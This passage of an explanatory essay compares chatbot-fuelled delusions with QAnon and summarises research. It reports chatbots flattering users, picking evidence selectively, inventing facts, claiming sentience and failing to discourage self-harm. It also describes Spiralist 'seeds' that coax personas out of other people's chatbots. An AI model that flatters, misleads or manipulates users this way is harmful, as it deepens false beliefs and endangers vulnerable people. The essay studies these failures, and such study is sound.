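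The fourth experiment tested leading models of the time, again allowing them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only about a fifth of its conversations and usually argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists instructions to promote such a theory, but most of the models tested did not resist them.

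Costello and colleagues also tested whether the new beliefs would last after a correction. After each conversation promoting a theory, a second chatbot corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people 5.8 points less convinced than they had been at the start. The result is encouraging, but the second chatbot had a transcript of everything the first had said and the correction came immediately, whereas nobody else has a transcript of the private chats that Bovell worries about.

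Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Among those who heard the case against a theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22. Conversations promoting a theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share willing to publish a supporting post by almost nine points, but neither increase was statistically significant.

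The researchers suggest that people are careful about sharing what might be false. If so, a chatbot would not be an effective way to recruit people to a movement like QAnon, which grew because its followers posted. But the same caution could make Bovell's problem worse, because others can't correct beliefs that people keep to themselves.

### AI could also draw beliefs together

The same persuasive power can bring people closer to a common account. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this within days of two shootings, the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024 and the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants who held conspiratorial views of the event talked to Google's Gemini, which tried to change their minds. Others either debated with Gemini whether cats or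 dogs make better companions or read a list of facts.

Belief fell by 7.0 points in the Trump shooting experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk murder experiment, compared with the group that discussed pets. The conversation also reduced belief more than the list did. This was surprising because so little was known about the Trump gunman. In that case, Gemini relied less on facts and more on urging caution and asking what evidence would change the person's mind. The researchers found no reliable difference between the parties in either experiment. Trust in the official explanation rose by about five points relative to the pets group in the Kirk experiment, but not reliably in the Trump experiment.

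These results count against the assumption that people who talk separately to AI must come to believe different things. If a few companies' models answer most of the public's questions, they could give millions of people much the same account, as the three television networks once did. A common account can still be wrong, as when Gemini told participants in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered.

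The effect on beliefs about later events was uneven. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was found hiding on his property. The odds of thinking that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden were about half as high among people who had earlier discussed their theories with Gemini as among the others. But the conversations about Kirk had no significant effect on theories about a shooting at a Michigan church soon afterwards.

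Both studies measured what a chatbot can do in one sitting when researchers tell it which way to argue. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), most research on AI persuasion is similarly brief and often has people rate a single message. Such research cannot show whether a chatbot could keep someone in a false world for months, or whether the beliefs it encouraged would form a coherent world. It also doesn't cover delusional spirals, in which a chatbot's tendency to agree strengthens a false belief even though nobody told it to deceive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, but those users may have differed from other people to begin with.

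Participants in these experiments also couldn't choose their chatbot. *QAnon believers blown away by ChatGPT ‘proof’ conspiracy is real* (The Daily Dot, 2024) reports that in October 2024, QAnon followers wanted to know why Michael Flynn, a former general they revered, had called QAnon "total nonsense". They were delighted when ChatGPT suggested that denying it gave him "plausible deniability". When one of them asked Grok, it treated QAnon as misinformation, and they decided that ChatGPT was the better source. They discussed this on a QAnon message board, where other followers could read both answers.

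## Chatbot delusions compared with QAnon

The QAnon followers who consulted ChatGPT took its answers back to a message board. Someone who came to a strange belief through a chatbot may have no such group to discuss it with. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, considers whether this difference matters in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. Psychiatrists don't count a belief as a delusion if it is common in the person's community. So a thousand people led to the same strange belief by social media wouldn't count as psychotic, while a thousand people each led to a different one by chatbots might. Alexander wonders whether this is a meaningful difference or only a result of how psychiatrists count cases.

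Alexander's own essay suggests that it is partly a real one. He thinks most people hold beliefs because their friends do, and few have a worked-out picture of the world to test them against. An odd idea can therefore spread through a large group of people who are otherwise well. Someone who voices an odd idea alone usually meets disagreement or a polite nod. A chatbot removes that check if it agrees and the user talks to little else. Alexander compares this to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which a shut-in adopts the delusions of a psychotic companion and usually recovers once the two are separated.

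In *One flew over Latent Space*, the blogger René Walter argues that chatbot delusions are also more personal than QAnon beliefs. QAnon followers all had to work with the same Q drops, whether or not these resonated with them. A chatbot builds on what the user has typed, so the delusion fits the user from the start. Walter calls the results personalised "drops of meaning" that nobody else can understand.

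| | QAnon | One person with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the clues? | Q, and followers searching the news and the web | The user, with additions from the chatbot |
| Who interprets them? | Bakers, for an audience | The user and the chatbot in turn |
| Who rewards a discovery? | Other followers, with attention and status | The chatbot, with praise |
| Who can object? | Other followers, relatives, journalists | Only the chatbot, until the user tells someone |
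| Can outsiders see the material? | Mostly yes | Not unless the user shares it |

QAnon's theories had to compete with one another, as Adrian Hon observed, but a chatbot can praise every idea its user has. A belief that develops this way never has to appeal to anyone else, so it should spread less easily than QAnon, but there is also nobody to weed out the worst ideas.

### How common chatbot delusions are

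Alexander tried to estimate the number of cases by surveying his blog's readers, who didn't know the subject in advance. He asked the 4,156 respondents whether they or anyone close to them, meaning family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends, had shown signs of "AI psychosis", the popular name for losing touch with reality after heavy chatbot use. About 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent had 150 people in this circle, or 623,400 in total, which gives one case in about 8,000 people. Because chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

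As a check, Alexander asked the same readers how many people close to them were named Michael or had an identical twin. Their answers nearly matched the known rates. This shows that the method can count friends with a given trait, but a friend's name is much easier to know than what the friend discusses with a chatbot. Alexander accepts that he will have missed cases that friends never noticed, and that his readers are richer, better educated and keener on AI than most people. Some of the cases may also have been more than a year old, which would make the yearly rate too high.

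Alexander's stricter estimate leaves out people who were already at risk. He could classify 66 of the readers' descriptions, and six didn't sound psychotic. Of the other 60 people, 19 already had a psychotic illness, 19 had another risk factor such as drug use, and 16 had become somewhat eccentric but could mostly live as before. The remaining six had apparently become fully psychotic without a known risk factor. That is a tenth of the 60, so he put the strict rate at 1 in 100,000 a year. Six second-hand descriptions are weak evidence for a rate, especially since a respondent may not have known about a friend's earlier diagnosis.

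Hospital records also suggest that chatbots mostly worsen existing problems. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises a study of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers found 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use. In 64% of these cases, the chatbot had amplified symptoms the patient already had. It rarely set off new ones. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it. The rate of one case in 7,700 patients is close to Alexander's figure, but the two are hard to compare because these people were already in treatment, the study covered more than three years, and the records would leave out anyone whose doctor never heard about the chatbot.

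These numbers are much smaller than the 5% or 6% of Americans who told pollsters they believed in QAnon. But a poll counts anyone who agrees with a statement, whereas Alexander and the Vanderbilt researchers counted people whose friends or doctors could see that something was wrong. Nobody knows how many people have developed milder false beliefs from using a chatbot but still live normally.

### Inside the conversations

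*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what happens in these chats. It analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message using 28 categories, and it agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of a sample of 560 labels.

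The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Over 80% of chatbot messages contained signs of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and validate what the user says. (The figure is over 70% in the paper's chart, which averages across participants.) This broad category includes summarising what the user has just said, which the chatbots did in 36.3% of messages and which any good listener does. More worryingly, 37.5% of chatbot messages attached grand significance to the user or the conversation. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind of thing "that becomes multibillion-dollar IP", whereas a QAnon baker had to win that sort of recognition from an audience.

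The logs also show chatbots mirroring users. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic.

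This sample cannot show how common such conversations are. Many participants came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. They also had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, so they can't say whether these chatbots flattered people more than chatbots usually do.

The delusions were less individual than Walter's argument implies. Nine of the 19 logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine contained discussions of AI sentience. Every participant talked with the chatbot about awakening, consciousness or similar themes. Two participants also felt they had to tell scientists, the media or other authorities what they had discovered, and one tried to found a church.

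### How agreement can produce a delusion

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether sycophancy could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Their simulated user starts out undecided about a claim that is in fact false, for instance that vaccines are dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

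1. The user states an opinion, choosing it in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous will say so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial reply picks at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
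4. The user updates their belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The update follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim by how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Here the ratio is 60 to 40, so each confirming reply multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each contrary reply cancels one confirming reply. Starting from even odds, twelve more confirming replies than contrary ones bring the odds to about 130 to 1, or just over 99% confidence, the level at which the researchers call a delusional spiral "catastrophic".

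The spiral occurs because the last step feeds back into the first. A user who has become more confident voices the claim more often, so the chatbot confirms it more often. A user who leans towards the truth becomes surer of it in the same way. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but became significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were sycophantic, half of users ended up convinced of the falsehood. Earlier research cited in the paper estimated that between 50% and 70% of leading models' replies were sycophantic.

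A simulated chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer people than the sycophantic one at every level, so inventing evidence isn't enough to explain this result.

A chatbot that never says anything false can still mislead by choosing what to mention. In the model, a single piece of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim, but the chance that at least one of two pieces supports it is 64%. So when the user says vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can usually find true evidence to support this. It might pass over a study that found no link with autism and report that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. The user assumes the chatbot chose its evidence at random and concludes that most of the evidence points to danger. Limiting the chatbot to true statements made spirals rarer, but they still increased significantly once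 10% of replies were sycophantic. GPT-4o selected evidence in the same way in the experiment where Costello and colleagues limited it to accurate arguments.

Warning the user also helps only partly. The researchers simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. If it agrees nearly every time, this user notices, discounts what it says and stays undecided. Moderate sycophancy is harder to detect because some of the chatbot's replies are informative. Warned users had far fewer spirals than unwarned ones, but still significantly more than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. From about 60%, the danger declined. Warned users fared worse with a sycophantic chatbot that stuck to true facts than with one that invented evidence, probably because carefully chosen facts are harder to detect as sycophancy.

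Real users have ignored their own suspicions too. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice. At one point he suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but his delusion kept getting worse.

The simulated user is more isolated than most real people, with no friends, newspapers or search engine. They also start out thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false. Someone who gives a claim one chance in a million would need a net 46 confirmations to reach 99%, and they would hardly ever voice it, so the chatbot would agree with their disbelief instead. The model therefore explains how a suspicion becomes a firm belief better than it explains where an outlandish idea comes from, which fits the Vanderbilt finding that chatbots mostly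 amplified existing symptoms.

The simulated chatbot isn't working toward a set conclusion, unlike a propagandist practising Berkowitz's guided apophenia. It would have confirmed the opposite view just as readily, and the user supplies the direction without noticing. Tom Pollak (2026), who studies AI-associated delusions, thinks chatbots make users feel that they are steering the conversation more than they are. He likens the thrill to that of "doing your own research", the phrase Adrian Hon kept hearing from QAnon followers. In both cases the conclusion feels like the person's own discovery. The designers could argue about whether QAnon had a puppetmaster, but a chatbot can have this effect without one if a company has trained it on users' approval, since users tend to approve of agreement.

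### What newer models do

Chatbots have improved unevenly since GPT-4o. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 harmed users, gave them to GPT-4o again and to newer models, and scored the next reply. They counted a reply as delusional if, for example, it endorsed a delusion or claimed sentience. In the original conversations, 86.2% of replies met this standard, but the researchers had picked those conversations because they were harmful, so GPT-4o's new replies are a fairer baseline. GPT-4o produced delusional content 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20.

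Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. Claude Opus 4.7 produced romantic or similarly attached replies about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer conversations were also more dangerous. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

Each model had to continue a conversation that another chatbot had already derailed, so some might never have reached that point on their own. But the test also left out the memory that many chatbots keep between conversations, and that memory could make the problem worse. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1, and companies have released others since.

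A model can also correct a user and flatter them in the same reply. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), one rater noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged false claims but often began its replies with a short phrase that seemed to validate the user.

Qwen3.5, a Chinese model and one of those tested in *DelusionEval*, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in that reasoning it frequently justified harmful replies as role-play or creative writing. In one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" the user's love made it alive. The test conversations came from people who had taken such claims as fact. This resembles the "dark play" that Davies saw in QAnon, where some participants didn't know they were playing.

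### When private delusions find company

The contrast between a crowd and a lone user does not hold for Spiralism, a loose online faith in awakened chatbots. It is named after the spirals that recur in the chatbots' messages. The software engineer Adele Lopez described it in September 2025 in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, after looking through at least hundreds of Reddit accounts. She found almost nothing like it before January 2025 and a surge starting in April, mostly among users of GPT-4o.

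In the pattern Lopez describes, a user announces that a chatbot persona has woken up, gives it a name and posts long manifestos on its behalf. Many users then share "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. Ordinary Reddit forums soon removed the posts, so believers often set up their own forums. QAnon's followers had also moved elsewhere when Reddit closed their boards.

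Rolling Stone's *This Spiral-Obsessed AI 'Cult' Spreads Mystical Delusions Through Chatbots* contrasts the believers it describes with the isolated people in most reports of AI psychosis. The believers find one another on Reddit and Discord, take titles such as Flamekeeper and Mirrorwalker, and work together to spread their beliefs. This gives them a forum and a status that a private chat doesn't, so they come much closer than isolated users to meeting Askonas's conditions for a game.

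Like a Q drop, a seed gives many people the same short text to start from. But QAnon followers interpreted the drop itself, whereas each Spiralist runs the seed in a private chat and gets a different reply. The replies are still surprisingly alike. Copying explains some of the similarity, but Pollak also points out that language models have all learned from the same myths, religious texts and science fiction. Walter mentions an experiment in which Anthropic let two copies of its model Claude talk to each other, and they drifted towards spiritual themes without being trained to. People who use similar models may therefore have similar revelations, even in private chats. However, Lopez couldn't tell to what extent Spiralists share an ideology rather than only themes.

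Spiralists may not need to agree about much. QAnon made claims about public events, and when the mass arrests it had predicted didn't happen, its followers had to explain why. Spiralists can trust the same source while each receives different messages from it. *Spiralware*, Pollak's survey of AI products that promise spiritual awakening, describes an app called Starseed Oracle. The app's website presented different answers to the same question as a sign that the oracle was working, since the user might have changed or entered another timeline. Under that rule, believers can receive different answers without contradicting each other.

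Nobody has measured how many people are involved. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) reports growing mutual validation in spiral communities but gives no count for the 2025 surge. Lopez found that psychosis was the exception, though she thought most cases harmed the user by reinforcing false beliefs. Pollak suspects that many cases are benign or even valuable.

He worries more about what he calls microcults, in which a guru releases a chatbot persona and each follower talks to it alone. The clearest example is The Architect, a chatbot that the influencer Robert Edward Grant released in 2025. It began as a free version of ChatGPT, moved to Grant's platform and is now a paid feature on a spiritual streaming service. In May 2026 Grant led paying followers around Stonehenge and other ancient sites in Britain, where they stood in a circle while someone held up a phone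 so The Architect could give ritual instructions.

These followers at least met in person. Pollak fears cults whose members never meet, leaving relatives and police with no group to find, only thousands of private conversations. A human leader can manipulate a limited number of people at once, but a chatbot could do it around the clock and remember everything each follower had confessed. Pollak offers this as speculation, and he thinks that society breaking up completely into pairs of one person and one AI is possibly the least likely outcome, because people will adapt.
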